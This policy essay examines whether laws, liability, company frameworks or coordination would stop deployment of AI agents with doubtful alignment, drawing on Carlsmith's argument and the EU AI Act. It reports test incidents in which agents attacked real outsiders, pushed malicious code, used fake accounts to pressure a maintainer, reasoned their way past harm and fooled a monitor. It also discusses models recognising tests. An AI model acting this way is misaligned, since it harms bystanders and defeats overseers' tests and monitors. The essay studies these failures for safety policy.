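# Would regulation, liability or coordination stop the deployment of AI agents whose alignment is in doubt?

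## The deployment premise and what it would take to defeat it

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps, acting and revising their plans based on the results, with little human direction. An agent is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intended, and nobody yet has a dependable way to confirm this for the most capable systems. Some researchers argue that a capable enough agent with the wrong goals could take power from people and keep it. Their argument also assumes that somebody will deploy such an agent while its goals are still in doubt, a premise that gets less attention than the technical ones. Government rules, exposure to lawsuits, company promises or agreements between companies might prevent that deployment, which would weaken the argument.

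*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates two routes to catastrophe. In the first, accidents or malicious people do the damage, for instance when someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon. In the second, the system itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The concern here is the second route, because a restraint that works well against misuse may do nothing about the system's own goals. In what follows, an alignment doubt is unresolved evidence or uncertainty about whether a system would pursue goals that its developers and users did not intend.

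### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument in steps and gave each a rough probability. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than "superintelligence", and several specialised systems working together could meet it.

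Each premise assumes the ones before it, and all carry the date 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" (40 percent).
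4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic and lasting loss in what humanity's future could be worth (95 percent).

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, and he has always described the numbers as unstable and subjective.

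Deployment appears in the incentives of premise 2, the superficial attractiveness of premise 3 and the words "some deployed" in premise 4, but it is not a separate premise in the list. Here, "the deployment premise" means the claim these share, that people will build and use such systems despite unresolved doubts about their alignment. Shorter versions of the argument can omit this step. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reduces the argument to preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. Deployment comes up there only in passing, in the remark that flaws in a system's specified goals would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy it in high-stakes settings anyway.

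Because the probabilities multiply, a restraint that halved the probability of premise 4 and left the others unchanged would halve the total, from about 5 percent to about 2.6. But Carlsmith already counts some restraint in his figures. He lists regulation among his reasons for going no higher than 40 percent on premise 3 and 65 percent on premise 4, and liability among his reasons on premise 3. So the existence of a law or a lawsuit is not in itself evidence against his estimate, which should fall only if restraints work better than he expected and should rise if they work worse.

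### How a doubtful system comes into use

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that behave well enough in testing to be very useful, but whose behaviour in testing does not settle what they will do later. He agrees that it would be odd for anyone to deploy a system that was plainly out of control. If house-cleaning robots kept killing people's cats, he says, the robot business would struggle and there would be few robots. Safety failures are also expensive. He cites estimates that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

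He counts a system as deployed once it moves out of a testing environment into a position of real influence on the world, even if people carry out its instructions. On that definition, internal deployment (a company's own use of a model before or without public release) can count. So can what he calls unintentional deployment, where a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence that nobody decided to give it. Failures before deployment are better than failures after it if developers notice them, because developers have more control and the system can do less harm.

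In his simplified model, the decision to deploy depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and on the gains and losses they attach to each possibility. Profit, power, prestige, scientific momentum and the chance to cure diseases all favour deployment, as does the wish to keep up with a competitor or to stop someone else from deploying first. The reasons against it are the commercial failure of an unreliable product, the decision-makers' fear for themselves and their families, concern for everyone else, and the legal, regulatory and reputational consequences of a system that goes wrong.

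How much those legal costs deter a developer depends on how likely its decision-makers think misalignment is. A developer who puts the chance at one in a thousand will treat a $100 billion liability as a $100 million expense. That estimate can be far too low, because a system with long-term objectives of its own would have reason to behave well until after its release. Carlsmith argues that passing every test, including the tests for deception, would therefore be weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. He doesn't claim that good behavior will fool everyone, but he thinks some developers will be more willing than others to gamble on the remaining uncertainty.

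People could also deploy misaligned systems knowingly. In his analogy, scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections for whoever uses them, but they would seize power if a good opportunity arose. In a pandemic the pressure to use them would be enormous, and anyone who declined would fall behind someone who didn't. In his comments in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel singled out this analogy as having moved him somewhat. Garfinkel is among the more sceptical readers of the technical argument and gave premise 3 a probability of 15 percent, but he largely agreed with the deployment section. He said that the reasons why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than anything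 else in the report.

### Who bears the cost

A company that bears only part of the harm it might cause will accept more risk than society would want, even if it is rational and well informed. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality.

The gap can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose deployment would earn a company $10 billion, while a failure would do $1 trillion of damage, of which the company would pay $100 billion. Deployment would be profitable for the company, on average, if the chance of failure were below 10 percent. If the $10 billion were the whole benefit to society, deployment would be worthwhile for society only below 1 percent. Between 1 and 10 percent, the company would therefore profit on average from a deployment that left society as a whole worse off. If users and patients gained another $40 billion, society's limit would rise to 5 percent, which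 is still half the company's.

Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where emitters suffer little of the harm their emissions cause. But he notes that the people who deploy a dangerous AI system could be among its victims, and soon, which gives them a motive for care that a coal plant's owner lacks. Still, one deployment may add only a little to the total risk, and small risks accumulate over many systems and companies. Competition makes this worse because safety work takes time away from improving capability. A developer who would have been careful in a secure position may take less care in a close race, and its rivals may then do the same.

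Carlsmith gives a reason not to conclude that deployment is inevitable. He points out that pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, yet there is no general race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the "bottom" far enough. Many of these mechanisms also make companies pay for harms they would otherwise pass on to others. He adds in a footnote that they do not always do so adequately, as climate change shows, and that the harms misaligned AI imposes on others could be extreme. He leaves how strong these mechanisms would be for AI as an empirical question.

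He is gloomier about coordination. Over time, more groups will be able to build APS systems, and without significant coordination they will differ in caution, values and incentives. Some may operate where the usual market, regulatory and liability pressures don't apply. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win, because the developer who most underestimates the danger tends to deploy. When assigning probabilities, he describes himself as pessimistic about international coordination and about making developers bear the full consequences of the risks they take, especially since the greatest harm would fall on future generations.

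Carlsmith's view has since become more detailed, and a little more hopeful about domestic regulation. By 2026 he was working at Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he speaks for himself, he calls himself "comparatively optimistic" about domestic regulation, though "still fairly pessimistic" in absolute terms. He thinks it fairly likely that governments will pass enforceable rules as AI transforms more of the economy, but leaves open whether those rules would be effective.

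### Four tests for a restraint

From here on, a restraint means any rule, legal exposure, promise or agreement that could stop or delay a deployment. This is more modest than a ban on the technology. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes a "cultural plateau", in which humanity survives because it bans the research and extremely powerful systems never arrive. Such a ban would block the argument before it reached deployment. A restraint on deployment has to work when the systems exist, or soon could, and people want to use them.

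Carlsmith's account of how deployment goes wrong suggests four things to ask of any candidate.

*Do doubts about alignment trigger the restraint?* The trigger is often a capability threshold, a level of computing power or measured ability above which extra duties apply, and an aligned model can cross it as easily as a misaligned one. Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If regulators must show that a system is dangerous, they have no evidence to use against one that behaves well in testing. That lack of evidence keeps the system off the market if the developer must instead show that it is safe. Carlsmith favours putting the burden on the developer, by making it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that the system meets clear safety standards. He describes that as vastly more than AI companies currently have to do.

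An order from a court or an agency can compel a company to stop deploying an AI agent, provided that the agency has the legal power to issue the order and is willing to do so. A fine or a damages award makes deployment more expensive, but a company with enough at stake may decide to pay. A company can break its own promise to stop whenever it chooses.

*Does the restraint cover every capable actor?* Premise 4 requires only that some systems be deployed, so restraining the most careful companies may change little. The restraint would also have to cover developers in other countries. It would have to cover internal deployment too, which a rule about public release may miss entirely.

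*Does it act in time?* A restraint can work before deployment, between deployment and serious harm, or only after the harm. Courts award damages after the harm, but the prospect of liability is supposed to change decisions beforehand. Carlsmith expects people to learn from failures. Frightening incidents could bring recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. He thinks such corrections could well be enough to avert catastrophe. They are less likely to work if capabilities advance quickly, because there would be little time between the first clear warning and the arrival of systems that are much harder to stop. People may also be slow to respond to a problem they know about. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions were still a growing problem when Carlsmith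 wrote.

People often doubt the whole argument because they hope there will be time to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning as the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, which says that humanity will have several chances to step in before things go badly wrong, and they find it insufficient. The tests help show what it leaves out, which is that a checkpoint helps only if the doubt comes to light there and someone there has the power to act on it.

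A restraint that passed all four tests would defeat the deployment premise. One that passed two or three could still make the premise less likely to hold, and several partial restraints might cover one another's gaps. Delay would also help if developers used the time to resolve the doubts about alignment.

### Many separate decisions, or one rule

Coverage deserves some arithmetic, because intuition tends to underrate it. Suppose that *n* developers can each build a system whose alignment is in doubt, and that each independently refrains from deploying it with probability 0.9. That is a fairly responsible industry. The probability that all of them refrain is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

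- with 5 developers, 0.59;
- with 10 developers, 0.35;
- with 20 developers, 0.12.

If twenty developers each independently have a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that at least one deploys is 88 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all twenty hold back, each would need about a 99.5 percent chance of doing so. Repeated decisions have the same effect as extra developers. If five companies each face the choice four times, they make twenty decisions, and the chance that they all hold back every time is 12 percent.

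The chance that a single binding rule holds does not fall as the number of developers grows. With seven or more developers, a rule with a 50% chance of holding is more reliable than separate decisions, because if each developer independently holds back with probability 0.9, all seven do so with probability 0.48. But if legislators choose the wrong trigger, or a later government repeals the law, the rule fails for everyone at once, and every developer whose caution depended on it is free to deploy.

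Treating developers' decisions as independent is a simplification that can mislead in either direction. Developers use similar methods, read the same research and hear about the same accidents, so their decisions will tend to be similar. In the extreme case where they all make the same decision, the chance that everyone refrains stays at 0.9 however many developers there are. They also watch one another. Carlsmith argues that in some versions of the race, each side wants to go slowly if the other does and to rush if the other rushes, so expectations of restraint or of rushing can be self-fulfilling.

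Assuming that all developers are equally cautious is also a simplification. Suppose that nine of ten developers each refrain with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.09. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten refrain is 8 percent, compared with 35 percent if each refrained with probability 0.9. Garfinkel's summary for Open Philanthropy describes a similar worry, that as more groups decide independently, it becomes more likely that one of them has misjudged the risk or has extreme preferences.

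The calculation also leaves out how much damage a deployment does. One system in use is enough to make the deployment premise true in its weakest form, but premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of harm, which might take many systems or might never happen. "A rule that binds everyone" is also a demanding condition. If a national law binds seven of the ten developers and holds perfectly, the other three still make their own decisions, and if each has a 0.9 probability of refraining, the chance that all three refrain is 73 percent.

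## What sets a restraint off: measured capability or doubts about alignment

Most of the AI rules and company policies in force by 2026 take effect when a model reaches a certain size or ability, whatever its goals. Accidents and direct evidence of misalignment can also prompt action, but few rules require a specific response to them.

### Counting computing power

The simplest trigger is the amount of computation used in training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data), and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law starts at 10^26, so this model would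 be subject to the European duties for systemic-risk models but not to the Californian law's duties.

The developer calculates its model's training compute itself. In the EU it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less risky than its compute suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Crossing either threshold brings extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but does not in itself block a release.

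One advantage of using training compute is that a developer knows the figure before training ends, and it is hard to dispute. But it is a crude measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which uses compute that isn't part of training. Lawmakers can keep adjusting the thresholds, but training compute still won't indicate a model's goals.

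### Testing for dangerous abilities

Capability tests measure something closer to the harm. Testers might ask a model to break into a simulated network, carry out a piece of AI research or answer questions that someone making a biological weapon would have, and compare its results with those of skilled people. The developer's staff do most of this testing, often alongside outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. The result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools or more time, or if it tried harder.

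Companies build their safety frameworks around capability tests. They describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, identify the ability it would need, choose tests that should give early warning of that ability, and say which safeguards they will add when the tests give that warning.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and OpenAI's leadership decides. Some of the abilities most relevant to misalignment, such as deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining safeguards, are only research topics and have no thresholds.

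The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. A model that reaches one needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before its external launch. For the more advanced levels of AI research ability, the company also wants a safety case before large-scale internal deployment. The framework's exploratory threshold for misalignment also depends on what a model can do, specifically whether it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

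Anthropic comes closest to addressing goals directly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that the company's policy had so far taken effect mainly because of misuse. Its commitments on misalignment applied to future models that passed a capability threshold, and the pilot was practice for those commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, alongside sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons. It records that the company had changed its thresholds for both of those areas since its previous risk report.

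Even these thresholds involve a good deal of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

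### What a capability threshold leaves out

Rule-makers still have good reasons to prefer capability as the trigger. They can agree on a threshold before anyone has a product to defend and apply it to every company in the same way, and companies can plan for it. Capability tests also address a fairly clear question. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls alignment testing a significantly harder scientific problem, because the tester has to find out whether a model that could misbehave will do so when it has the chance.

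If extra duties depend on measured capability, a system below the threshold can have bad goals and face none of them. A coding agent of modest ability, for example, could wipe a company's servers without threatening humanity. This gap matters less for Carlsmith's argument, because APS systems are very capable by definition. But an APS system can consist of several specialised systems, and a regulator who checks models one at a time could find each of them below the threshold.

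The other, more serious gap is that a developer can often meet its obligations for a system above the threshold even when nobody can verify the system's goals. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer adds filters that block dangerous answers, monitors its users and secures the model against theft. These are sensible measures against misuse, and they allow the company to release the model under its framework, but they don't reduce the doubt about the model's own goals.

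### Making the developer show that the system is safe

Carlsmith favours the alternative, which is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that doubt would itself trigger the restraint. The developer's safety case can rest on three kinds of claim: that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would catch it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Only the last is about alignment, and it is by far the hardest to support.

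A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, that an aligned model passes the test 95 percent of the time, and that a misaligned one passes 20 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 percent. Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test four times in five, and then passes as often as an aligned one. It will pass 80 percent of the time overall, and a pass will lower the chance of misalignment only from 10 percent to almost 9 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

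A clean result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage, although refusals were frequent. By the end of July, AISI was dealing with a model that had attacked strangers on the internet.

Anthropic's August risk report is the most developed attempt at a safety case on misalignment, and it uses all three kinds of claim. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It also makes claims about its choice of threats and the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment. Anthropic lists as one limitation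 that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, the most capable of which was used only inside the company.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

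METR's review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Of the three kinds of support for the safety case, METR relied mostly on the one unrelated to alignment, which will weaken as models become more capable.

### Agents that attacked real targets

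Incidents are another possible trigger, and several occurred in 2026. In July, UK AISI was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Researchers counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

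At first it was unclear whether the incident showed a failure of alignment. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident might reflect a badly designed test more than a failure of alignment.

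Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

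The researchers think this points to "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave many bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and all the ones they classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that let it continue its task. They are cautious about the cause because they had no access to details of the training. The gap between the model's answers and its conduct is worrying for anyone designing a trigger, because a developer who had checked Mythos 5's alignment by asking it questions would have been reassured.

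The institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, although its reasoning usually described the results it was seeing as fabricated. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were below 10 percent, and the newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were at 1 percent or less. These newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

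Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as the institute's analysis, reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". So the developer and the government testers agree that this was a serious alignment failure. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether later models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. A regulator deciding whether to allow the next model's release would need to know which explanation is right.

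Anthropic had meanwhile found four cases in which its own models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. The models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing other goals or hiding what they did. The cases show capable agents taking serious actions that nobody intended, for reasons their developer did not foresee, though these actions fall short of the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument.

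Other companies had similar incidents. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and OpenAI then published a series of notices and reports on misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at Meta and at Google, which said that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

Incidents are an appealing trigger because they are events rather than predictions, but somebody has to notice them. Anthropic's four cases came from tests that it regularly runs before release, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three cases but missed the fourth, and Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million. When it disclosed the Mythos 5 case on 30 July, the model had been out for weeks.

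Somebody also has to decide whether an incident is evidence of misalignment. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller study concluded that they reflected two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled this better. If a law had required a halt on evidence of misalignment, Anthropic's first account would have been a reason not to halt.

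### What the findings changed

Neither METR's review nor the AISI incident is known to have stopped or delayed a deployment. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, before the incident, and released newer models afterwards. METR reviewed models that were already in use, inside or outside the company, and agreed that the risk was low, so its review gave no obvious reason to stop anything. The US government suspended a model that June, before both findings.

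In response to the incidents, AISI stopped leaving internet access on by default in its cyber tests and tightened its security and monitoring. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed, expanded its monitoring, set new requirements for outside partners and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. These changes make a repeat less likely during testing, but none of them requires Anthropic to hold back a model that does badly on the new tests.

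OpenAI went further after its own incident. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI also delayed a model release that month, citing a safety review, though it is unclear whether the hack was the reason. An incident can evidently lead a company to slow down, but OpenAI did so by choice, and another company with the same evidence could choose differently.

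It would be hard to write an effective law that sets a maximum rate of bad behaviour, because the measured rate depends on the test. In Anthropic's own replication of a cyber exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30 percent of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of harmful behaviour of 1 percent or below. These figures don't contradict each other, because the scenarios and the definitions of harm differ. But under a limit of, say, 5 percent, both newer models would have passed AISI's test and failed Anthropic's.

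### The case for acting on capability anyway

These points make the case for capability triggers stronger than it looked at the start. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, evaluators can rule one out without knowing the model's goals. METR reached its verdict on Anthropic's models in roughly this way. Carlsmith defines an APS system by a list of abilities, so a threshold set safely below them could in principle stop such systems before misalignment could be catastrophic. The threshold would need a margin for tests that underestimate a model and for models that improve after testing. Early warning thresholds exist to provide that margin. If METR is right that Anthropic's models may have crossed one while the risk was still low, that threshold was in roughly the right place.

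Safeguards that companies adopt because of a measured ability can also help against misalignment, even if they were meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Such filters stop an attack whether a criminal asked for it or the model came up with it. By contrast, one of the monitors Anthropic designed to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

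As models improve, though, tests will no longer be able to show that they are incapable of catastrophic harm. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards and alignment make their models safe, and METR found the evidence for this thin. A capability threshold would make proof of alignment unnecessary only if crossing it meant stopping until that evidence was much better. Under the EU and Californian laws, crossing the threshold adds duties, and under the companies' frameworks it mostly adds safeguards and another review.

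## Laws already in force in the European Union and the American states

A hypothetical company has revenue of $20 billion a year and a model well above both compute thresholds. In three weeks it wants to release a coding agent built on that model in Europe, California and New York. In simulated exercises the agent sometimes hid its mistakes from supervisors, and its reasoning suggests that it often recognises when it is being tested. The company's researchers disagree about whether this behaviour comes from clumsy training or from goals that nobody intended. The agent has not harmed anyone so far.

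### What the company files in Brussels

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, lists four extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, but they don't need anyone's permission to release them.

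The Act leaves open how much mitigation is enough. Developers can settle this by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission web page. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

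Suppose the invented company has signed the Code. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, requires it to confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before the release, so it has one week left if it hasn't done so. Before the release, it must also complete a full risk assessment, which means identifying the systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risks again. It then sends a Model Report on all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, confirms that the report is due before the model goes on the market.

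The doubt about the agent's goals belongs in that assessment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code singles out loss of control as one of four risks needing particular attention, along with biological and similar weapons, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. It also instructs signatories to apply the precautionary principle where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. On paper, the Code comes closer than the state laws to making doubt about alignment a trigger.

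But the company writes, justifies and applies its own criteria for what risk is acceptable. If it finds the risk unacceptable, the Code commits it to holding back until that changes. If it decides that a few hidden mistakes in a simulation are an acceptable risk, it can file its report and release the model on schedule. The company must describe in its framework whether governments have any influence on the decision, but it can answer that they have none. It sends the Model Report to the AI Office but doesn't have to wait for approval.

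### How the Commission could stop the agent

The Commission has a power that could keep the agent off the European market. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A developer that ignores either request risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. Before any request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

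The Commission would have to examine the model itself to reach a substantiated concern. It has the power to do so, both to check compliance and to investigate systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, lets evaluators ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track their work. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this in its comments on the draft, because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. An agent that recognises tests without the developer's help would still be a problem.

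With three weeks to go, an ordinary evaluation would probably come too late. The same regulation also allows an urgent interim order, which is faster and can keep a model off the market. The order requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a finding that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act. The second condition is harder to meet here, because a company that did its assessment, wrote its report and came to a generous conclusion may have broken nothing. The Commission could argue that an assessment this generous is a failure to assess and mitigate, and it might be right, but it would have to make that case quickly and with less information than the company has.

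The interim power may also be legally weak, because the Act does not expressly empower the Commission to issue such orders against model developers. The Commission wrote that power into procedural rules whose stated legal basis is the Act's provisions on evaluations and fines, so a developer facing an order could argue that the Commission had exceeded its authority.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The procedural rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). On its page about the new powers, the Commission played down the change. It described technical dialogues with developers as the "first tool of choice" and said that in one important way nothing would change in August.

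By early December, no fine, recall or forced withdrawal involving a general-purpose model under the Act was publicly known. Four months is a short time, and because the dialogues are private, a developer could have changed or delayed a release at the AI Office's urging without the public knowing. The Commission has been more willing to act on misuse. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January, after manipulated sexual images connected with the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform. The investigation was opened under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services.

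Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 developers and warned that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years. They found the AI Office's staff excellent but constantly busy with urgent deadlines, and said nobody was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

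### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment is best known for delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for certain safety-critical products. It did not postpone the rules for frontier models, and it left unchanged the duties for models with systemic risk, the power to evaluate and withdraw them, and the fines.

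It did change the standing of the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code through an implementing act, and instead publishes its own assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies. Signing therefore helps the invented company argue that it complies, but does not settle the question.

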